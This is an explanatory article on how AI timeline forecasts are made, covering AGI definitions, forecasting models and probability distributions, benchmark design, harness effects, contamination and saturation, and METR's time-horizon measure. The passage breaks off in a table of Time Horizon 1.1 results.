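# Forecasting AI timelines with open forecasting models, benchmarks and scenarios

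## What AI timeline forecasts predict and what they are made of

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing all of a software company's code or doing any desk job as well as the person who now holds it. AI companies, academic surveys, forecasting sites and a handful of small research groups publish such estimates, and their dates lie decades apart. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on a survey of AI researchers, points out that the date determines how much time society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. Published dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

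A *milestone* is a capability whose arrival someone forecasts. A *timeline* is the time until a milestone arrives. A *trajectory* is the path AI takes before and after the milestone, and how fast it moves along that path.

Timelines can also be confusing because people measure the time until different events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post from November 2026, lists several, including the development of an AI system with particular capabilities, some impact in the physical world, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A company could have an AI system with those capabilities running in its data centre well before anything outside the building changed.

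Two forecasters can also agree on a date and disagree about how fast AI will progress after it, which a single date doesn't show. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives an example of how views on dates and speed can differ. The group, which wrote the 2025 scenario AI 2027, also runs a forecasting model, meaning a set of equations and parameters that outputs dates or probabilities. In January 2026 one of its members, Eli Lifland, expected the Automated Coder (the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding) about a year and a half later than the date the forecasting model gave. But he expected AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a year and a half earlier than the forecasting model's date. He thought the model's takeoff, the period of faster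 progress after AI has automated much of AI research, was too slow because the equations left out automated hardware research and automation in the wider economy.

### Why "AGI" is several milestones

Most headlines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term covers several related milestones, and which definition a forecast uses can change the predicted date by decades.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that more than half of its standing panel of experts will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and in which year that would happen if it does. The experts' median year was 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether AGI predictions can be scored, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms an expert in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more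 than five times what a human costs. The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That definition has no cost limit and doesn't require a panel vote.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition of AGI used by Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, as both too strict and too lenient. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other fields, so an AI system might take over remote office work and still fail the test. It also omits pursuing long tasks independently and having new scientific insights, so a system that passes might be unable to do most remote jobs.

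The wording of a question can change a forecast as much as its substance. In the AI Impacts survey, which reached researchers in December 2024, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2042 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so one would expect similar answers, but the dates are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. Given that gap, neither date deserves much weight on its own.

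At the other extreme, Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of forecasts for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Lee objects that nobody will know how to grade it. The prediction lacks a *resolution*, which is the rule for deciding the answer to a forecasting question and the later application of that rule.

### The tools

AI timeline forecasts come from four kinds of tools. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems over time. Much of the rest uses benchmark results as input.

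| Tool | Input | Output | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark series | Scores of successive AI systems on the same tasks | A trend, which a forecaster can extend to a chosen score | The scores, given access to the tasks and the AI systems; the choice of curve |
| Forecasting model | Equations and parameter values, some measured and some guessed | Dates or probabilities for milestones | The calculation, by rerunning it with other values |
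| Scenario | Judgements about the likely course of events, plus invented detail | A dated or branching story | Each dated claim, once its date has passed |
| Survey or forecasting question | A worded question and people's judgements | A spread of answers, usually cut down to a median | The wording, the sample and the resolution |

These tools influence one another. A forecasting model may use a benchmark trend as its main input, and people may change their own predicted dates after seeing a model's output, as Lifland did in December 2024. Agreement between two tools is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when both use the same measurements.

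Extrapolating a benchmark trend gives a future score, but forecasters still have to decide what score would amount to AGI, and much of their disagreement is about that step. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* found that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 also tended to forecast faster benchmark gains, though Epoch adds that long timelines do not require slow gains. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ chiefly over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level machines, so a record score should change Lifland's forecast a fair amount and Erdil's hardly at all.

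In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that he and his co-authors tried to base the scenario on what they thought most likely on large matters, such as timing and government involvement, but then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. Even ten independent details with a 70% chance each have only about a 3% chance of all being right. A scenario can therefore be a good guide to direction and pace even though its exact story will almost certainly not happen.

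### What "open" can mean

Forecasters describe their work as open when outsiders can get at some part of it, and it matters a lot which part.

Open code lets a reader rerun the calculation and look for mistakes, and open parameters let the reader change a specific assumption and see how the forecast moves. Suppose a milestone requires some quantity to grow sixteenfold, which is four doublings. If the quantity doubles every six months, the milestone arrives in two years; a reader who thinks nine months is more accurate can enter that instead and get three years. The disagreement is then about one number that somebody could measure. Readers can still misread a forecast whose parameters are visible. The AI Futures Project's public website used to show Lifland's parameter values by default, and several newspapers reported the resulting dates as the view of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, the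 scenario's lead author. AI Futures Project staff then changed the default.

Open *data* let outsiders check the measurements behind a forecast, and recent forecasts are weakest in this respect. In November 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) and named the METR report as the biggest single reason. Readers can check the modelling for errors, as the forecasters asked them to, but they cannot inspect the redacted evidence behind METR's estimate.

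Open *task sets* let anyone test a new AI system on a benchmark and find faulty questions in it. However, tasks published online can end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization.

An open forecasting model is different from an open-weight AI system, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The two are easy to confuse because both have "parameters", but in a forecasting model these are a short list of quantities, such as a doubling time, while in an AI system they are the billions of numbers that training produces. An open forecasting model can be about AI systems that only their makers can download. Forecasters measure open-weight systems, which are convenient because a researcher can run an old one on a new benchmark without asking a company's permission.

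### Forecasts as probability distributions

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates. Here is an invented example for some milestone, as seen at the end of 2026.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 14% | 40% |
| 2030 | 11% | 51% |
| 2031–2035 | 24% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

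The *mode* is the most likely year, here 2028. The *median* is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, here late 2030. The *10th percentile* and *90th percentile* are the dates by which that chance is 10% (the end of 2027) and 90% (the end of 2050). The median is about three years after the 10th percentile and about twenty years before the 90th.

That lopsidedness is typical. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, but delays have no upper limit, so the distribution has a long right tail. Each late year is improbable, but together the many late years pull the median past the mode. In the example, 74% of the probability lies after the most likely year. Evidence against early dates can therefore leave a forecaster less certain than before. An AI Futures Project author, replying to a reader, explained that if timelines start to look longer, the uncertainty spreads over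 more years in the right tail, partly because computing power and human labour grow more slowly the further ahead one projects.

Confusing the mode with the median has already distorted press coverage. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028. *AI 2027* kept its story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Some months later, The Guardian, The Independent and others compared that mode with a newer figure of a different kind and reported that the forecast had moved much later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, which is about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from the modal year of 2027 overstates the shift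 by a year.

The newer figure in most of those articles was the date a forecasting model gives when every parameter is set to its median value. That date is neither a median nor a mode, and AI Futures Project staff warn that it can differ significantly from the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with parameter values drawn at random from their ranges. For example, if a milestone requires two independent breakthroughs, each with a median date of 2030, putting both medians into the model gives 2030. But the chance that both have happened by then is only one in four, so the true median is later.

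Forecasters then use their judgement to adjust the model's output for factors the equations omit, and label the result "all things considered". In April 2025, two variants of the group's forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland settled on 2030 after this adjustment.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an event assuming that something else is true. The most important condition in this field is that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project adopted this condition explicitly in August 2026, after finding that its written material implied an allowance for slowdowns while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. It now gives dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing the odds of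 various slowdowns. Lifland and colleagues also assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" when they wrote in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher, AI that can replace all human researchers at an AI company, would likely arrive in 2027.

Converting a conditional forecast into an unconditional one requires the probability of the condition and the forecast if the condition fails. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. Reporting the 60% without its condition therefore overstates the forecaster's probability for the milestone. The expert panel's date of 2050 is conditional too, because it assumes that a majority of panelists will recognise AGI before 2100. A panelist who gives that condition an 80% chance, and whose median year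 is 2050 if it is met, puts only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a known flaw of conditional questions is that they also capture correlation, when people usually want to know what one event would *cause*. Governments would presumably be more likely to intervene if AI were advancing alarmingly fast, so the futures without intervention would include a disproportionate share in which AI was slow anyway. A forecaster who averaged over those futures would get later dates than one who imagined the present course continuing without intervention. "As fast as is technically feasible" fits the second approach better, though few published forecasts make this explicit. If a government does halt training, a missed date no longer counts against the forecast, so it matters who decides whether the intervention was "substantial".

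### Scoring a probability

We can judge a forecaster's probabilities only over many forecasts, because a single event can't show whether a forecast of 10% was right or wrong. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events she gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, and so on.

The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. A forecaster can score 0.81 on one question and still do very well overall. Someone who gives 10% to each of ten events, exactly one of which happens, averages 0.09. Answering 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.25.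 If half the answers turn out to be yes, those 50% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but calibration alone is not enough because they are useless for telling which events are more likely.

Both measures need questions that have resolved, and the arrival of AGI may be decades off. Forecasters therefore get their track records from short-range questions or from comparing a predicted trajectory with events so far. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made such a comparison for their own scenario. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These dates hold only if the pace stays constant, which they did not expect. They thought growth in computing power and human labour would probably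 slow, reducing the pace, while automated research would increase it.

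## How benchmarks are built and how their scores are extrapolated

A benchmark score depends on which skill people choose to test, which tasks they collect, how their program marks the answers and which tools they let the AI system use. Some of these choices change the score by tens of points, so anyone who fits a curve to a series of scores needs to know how the benchmark works. FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3 are useful examples because AI companies have reported progress on all three, and all three had problems in 2026.

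### Choosing a skill and collecting tasks

FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had more than 70 mathematicians write new problems for it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in AI systems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Such problems are slow to write, and Tier 4 began with only 50.

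SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each is paired with the change that resolved it. The AI system gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. Many of the original tasks were unfair, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them in 2024, with three engineers on each task. The 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified.

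The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as a test of learning something unfamiliar. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, gets no instructions, and must act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that general knowledge would not help. They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random, and aimed for levels that such a program would win at most once in 10,000 tries.

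### Marking the answers and measuring people

On FrontierMath, the AI system submits a short piece of Python code that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A program checks only the answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as a proof. In a comment on the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a mathematician who wrote some of the problems thought they varied greatly in how easy their answers were to guess.

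SWE-bench grades an AI system's code by running tests that the system never sees. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should continue to pass. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

ARC-AGI-3 scores AI systems by comparing them with people, so the foundation paid 486 members of the public to come to a testing centre in San Francisco and play games they had never seen. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so a typical person may well not finish them all.

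For each level, the foundation sets the human baseline, *h*, at the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. An AI system that completes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)². If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI system that uses 20 scores 25% and one that uses 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. The baseline excludes people who gave up on the level, so it is a higher standard than the average player's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

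### The harness and the budget

To play a game, an AI system needs software that shows it each frame, passes its moves to the game and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. This software, together with any tools it offers, is the *harness*. The budget limits how long the AI system may continue. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows a Python tool and a million tokens (pieces of text, read or written), and forces an answer once the AI system has used 660,000. The ARC Prize Foundation stops an AI system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

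At launch in March 2026, the foundation gave every AI system the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the system and not the ingenuity of people who write harnesses. It had some evidence that a harness could raise a score without making the system better at games in general. A harness from Duke University took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Without a special harness, Opus 4.6 had the best official score at launch, 0.50%.

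But a minimal harness involves design choices too. In July, OpenAI's staff found that the official harness discarded the AI system's private reasoning after every move, so the system had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, then showed an even bigger gap.

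| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's AI systems and lets them carry forward only the notes they save. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

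I would not call either figure the true one.

The Standard score is better for comparing companies, and the adapter score is closer to what a customer gets. Mixing the two makes a trend line misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how Astra's 99.9%, an adapter score, spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a Standard score, including in the outlet's own coverage. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

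Harness makers also publish scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If the score comes from the public games, it is weak evidence of the model's ability, because the foundation has released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human games.

The newest result needs the same care. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first AI system to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The gain is 0.1 percentage points if measured from 99.9%, but about 37 points if measured from 62.7%.

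None of these scores account for computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game count, so an AI system can think for any length of time without penalty. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. That is about 27 times the roughly $12.78 per game that ARC Prize paid its human players before bonuses. The expert panel's definition of AGI would rule out this ratio, because it allows AI to cost at most five times as much as a human.

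### Finding the errors

Some mistakes in benchmarks went unnoticed for years. For its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 system had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers check each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

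The error rate for the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%, because problems with unfair tests are concentrated among those that AI systems fail. The engineers found about 82 flawed problems, so at least about 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. They looked only at failures, so they would also have missed any test that accepts a wrong solution, since those problems look solved.

Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath were larger. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faulty Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one with a bad grader and one with a bad problem statement. By May an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. In June Epoch released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The change raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath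 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements. The errors had therefore done little harm to comparisons between AI systems, but more to extrapolation, which depends on how far the best system is from the highest possible score.

### Fitting a curve to the scores

Suppose a benchmark has a few easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. If AI systems improve at a steady rate, their scores rise slowly as they solve the easy tasks, quickly as they solve the many middling ones, and slowly again as they solve the hardest. The score therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time, whereas a straight line would eventually pass 100%.

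How a benchmark's score changes as AI improves depends on how difficult its tasks are. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes a bad case, the International Mathematical Olympiad at which AI systems solved five of six problems. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved, so an AI system could have improved a great deal without its score changing.

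The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here S is the score at time t, L is the ceiling that the score approaches, t₀ is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging gives

ln(S / (L − S)) = k(t − t₀)

The left side grows by the same amount every month, so a forecaster who has chosen L needs only two scores to work out k and t₀.

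The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of the score rose from ln(74.9/25.1) = 1.09 to ln(80.9/19.1) = 1.44, so the growth rate k is 0.35/6 = 0.058 a month. A score of 90% corresponds to ln(90/10) = 2.20, which is another 0.75 away. At that rate, the rise would take 13 months, so the forecast for 90% is March 2027.

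With a ceiling of 90%, the same two scores give 1.60 and 2.18, and k is 0.097 a month. This curve is steeper, but it flattens sooner and never reaches 90%. The table shows the number of months from February 2026 to each target.

| Target score | Straight line | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 88% | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 90% | 9 | 13 | never |
| 95% | 14 | 26 | never |

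Both curves pass exactly through both data points, so a forecaster cannot determine the right ceiling from the scores alone, and the outside evidence conflicts. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, which suggests a ceiling of 90–95%. It also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one AI system. OpenAI's later audit implies a ceiling of at most about 84% if nobody can pass the flawed tests fairly. The 87% probably includes some problems that AI systems passed by luck or from memory, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

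Small errors in the scores also change the forecast. If the second score had been 79.9%, a difference of five problems, the 100% curve would reach 90% after 17 months instead of 13. The curve also smooths over jumps. Extended backwards, it gives 65% for the end of 2024, when o3 raised the record from 55.0% to 71.7%.

More data points help, but early ones help less, because a logistic curve well below its halfway mark looks like exponential growth whatever its ceiling. The ceiling is therefore hardest to estimate early on, when a long-range forecast would be most useful. If most of Epoch's flags were right, a mathematician answering honestly could not have scored 100% on the original FrontierMath, so forecasts that extrapolated towards 100% assumed too high a ceiling.

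### What saturation hides

A benchmark is saturated when the best AI systems score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch's private test set for that tier has 41 problems, so missing one would give that score. A slightly better system and a vastly better one would both solve at most one more problem.

ARC-AGI-3 shows the same thing within a single AI system. In the Standard harness, changing Astra's reasoning effort moves its score by as much as 45 points. In the adapter, all the settings score within about three points of each other, and "high" scores above "maximum".

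After a benchmark saturates, forecasters still know roughly when AI systems reached a given level, but they can no longer measure how fast the systems are improving. Progress can seem to slow down when it hasn't. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by six points in six months. On SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, AI systems went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. On a logistic scale with a ceiling of 100%, that is more than five times as fast as the rise on SWE-bench Verified. The two periods may differ, but part of the slowdown on the older benchmark probably came from the benchmark itself.

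Designers respond to saturation by making a harder test, which starts a new series of scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) traces this pattern through three versions of ARC-AGI. The first was a set of grid puzzles on which most AI systems scored below 20% for five years, until 2024. The second had harder puzzles, and the third replaced puzzles with games. In a preview of ARC-AGI-3, a small purpose-built system scored 12.58% on a few hidden games. At the full launch, the best general-purpose AI systems scored under 1%. These scores come from different kinds of system and different releases of the test, so joining them on a chart would wrongly suggest that AI had got worse.

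To link scores on an old benchmark to scores on a new one, researchers need AI systems with middling scores on both. These may be scarce, because a system with a middling score on the old benchmark often scores close to zero on the new one. Even correcting a benchmark breaks the series of scores, so Epoch had to add scores for earlier AI systems on the new version of FrontierMath. Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by estimating one capability index from many overlapping benchmarks, or by measuring tasks by how long they take humans, as METR does.

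### Whether higher scores mean greater ability

An AI system may have seen a benchmark's answers in training. OpenAI looked for such contamination by having GPT-5 question three AI systems about SWE-bench Verified. Given a snippet of one task, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the fix. These examples show that the AI systems had seen some of the tasks, but not how much the exposure raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It has since audited SWE-Bench Pro for flaws too.

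Keeping the problems private is the obvious remedy, and Epoch has published only twelve from FrontierMath. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it. According to *Thinking Machines*, OpenAI had access to nearly the whole set at the time of o3's result, with 50 problems held back for independent testing. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it didn't train on the problems, though access doesn't prove that it did. Another approach is to keep replacing public questions with new ones, as the makers of the RealMath benchmark intend to do, according to *First Proof* (2026).

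Keeping test tasks private also doesn't stop a company from training on millions of similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its first two benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated ARC's number codes into colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation therefore deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the 25 public ones.

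That makes memorisation a weak explanation for Astra's 62.7%, but doesn't show which ability improved. The foundation argues that reading the grid was never the bottleneck, whereas *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes performance mainly to perception rather than planning. ARC Prize counts Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but declines to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

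Companies also work specifically to raise the scores they publish. Epoch notes that Anthropic often listed SWE-bench Verified first when announcing an AI system, and that raising the score was some people's job. *First Proof* notes that answers a program can check are also convenient for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system practises tasks and gets rewarded for correct results. Benchmarks that are cheap to run because a program grades them are therefore also easy to train for.

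It also biases the choice of tasks. Epoch's example is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems with quick, clear feedback. Solving them is quite unlike doing research on a codebase of millions of lines, so a high score would not show that AI can automate AI research.

Human graders can judge messier work, but grading it takes a lot of time and effort. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes experts who met at Harvard for two days to review proofs by AI systems, when reviewing a single proof normally takes half a year or more. They accepted proofs with small, fixable flaws, and some answers were so borderline that the final scores were uncertain. OpenAI's GDPval also uses trained reviewers to grade professional work, a method OpenAI calls resource-intensive. These tests are closer to the work that forecasters care about, but few groups have the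 resources to repeat them for every new AI system, so they produce too few scores to fit a curve.

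## Measuring AI by the length of task it can complete

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare AI systems as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR gets round this by measuring how long each task takes a skilled person and finding the length at which an AI system starts to fail more often than it succeeds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) calls this length the time horizon. METR's chart of horizons against release dates has become very influential in AI forecasting. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project considers it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and the group's forecasting model uses horizons to estimate when AI will automate coding.

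### Timing people on the tasks

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, each marked by a program. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

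METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as fast as they could. Their attempts took 2,529 hours in all. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

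These professionals had never seen the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested some tasks from METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour task on METR's scale therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, but might take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

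### From success rates to a horizon

Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, using software that gave it tools. METR counts an attempt as a success if it reaches a threshold based on human performance, and then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from five minutes to ten changes the exponent by the same amount as going from five hours to ten.

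The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's results for that AI system on the original suite: 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers are enough to work out the slope. Odds of 80% to 20% are 4 to 1, so

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585

This means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The fitted curve gives these chances:

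| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

A flatter curve also makes METR's measurement of a horizon less precise. For the AI systems in the original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was almost 11 times shorter. On a curve that flat, raising the success rate by five percentage points around the midpoint lengthens the 50% horizon by 41%. With a fivefold gap between the two horizons, the same change would lengthen it by only 26%.

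Other curves are possible. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an AI system's success rate falls exponentially with task length, as it would if the chance of failure were the same in every minute of the task. The chance of success on a task of length t would then be p = 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. This puts Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 93 minutes instead of the logistic curve's 27. The curves differ much more at 99% reliability, where the horizon is about 7 seconds on the logistic curve and 4 minutes on the half-life curve. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

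Both curves are based on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, finds that the logarithm of the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling a task's length therefore doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount.

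To get the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the AI system's release date and fits a straight line. In the original paper, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts. GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for the later o1, but o1 gave up too early in half of its failures.

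### What a horizon does and does not mean

A 40-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, not how long it works unattended. METR says that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The task must also be hard to split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complicated program can be a long task because each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of the earlier ones.

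A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its attempts at tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks belonged to which group could get much more out of GPT-5 than the 50% figure suggests.

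The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the time horizons there differ in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A single figure for "AI's time horizon" therefore applies only to a particular kind of work.

### The revisions of 2026

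In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also retested 14 AI systems, and the table gives some of their 50% horizons in minutes.

| AI system | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
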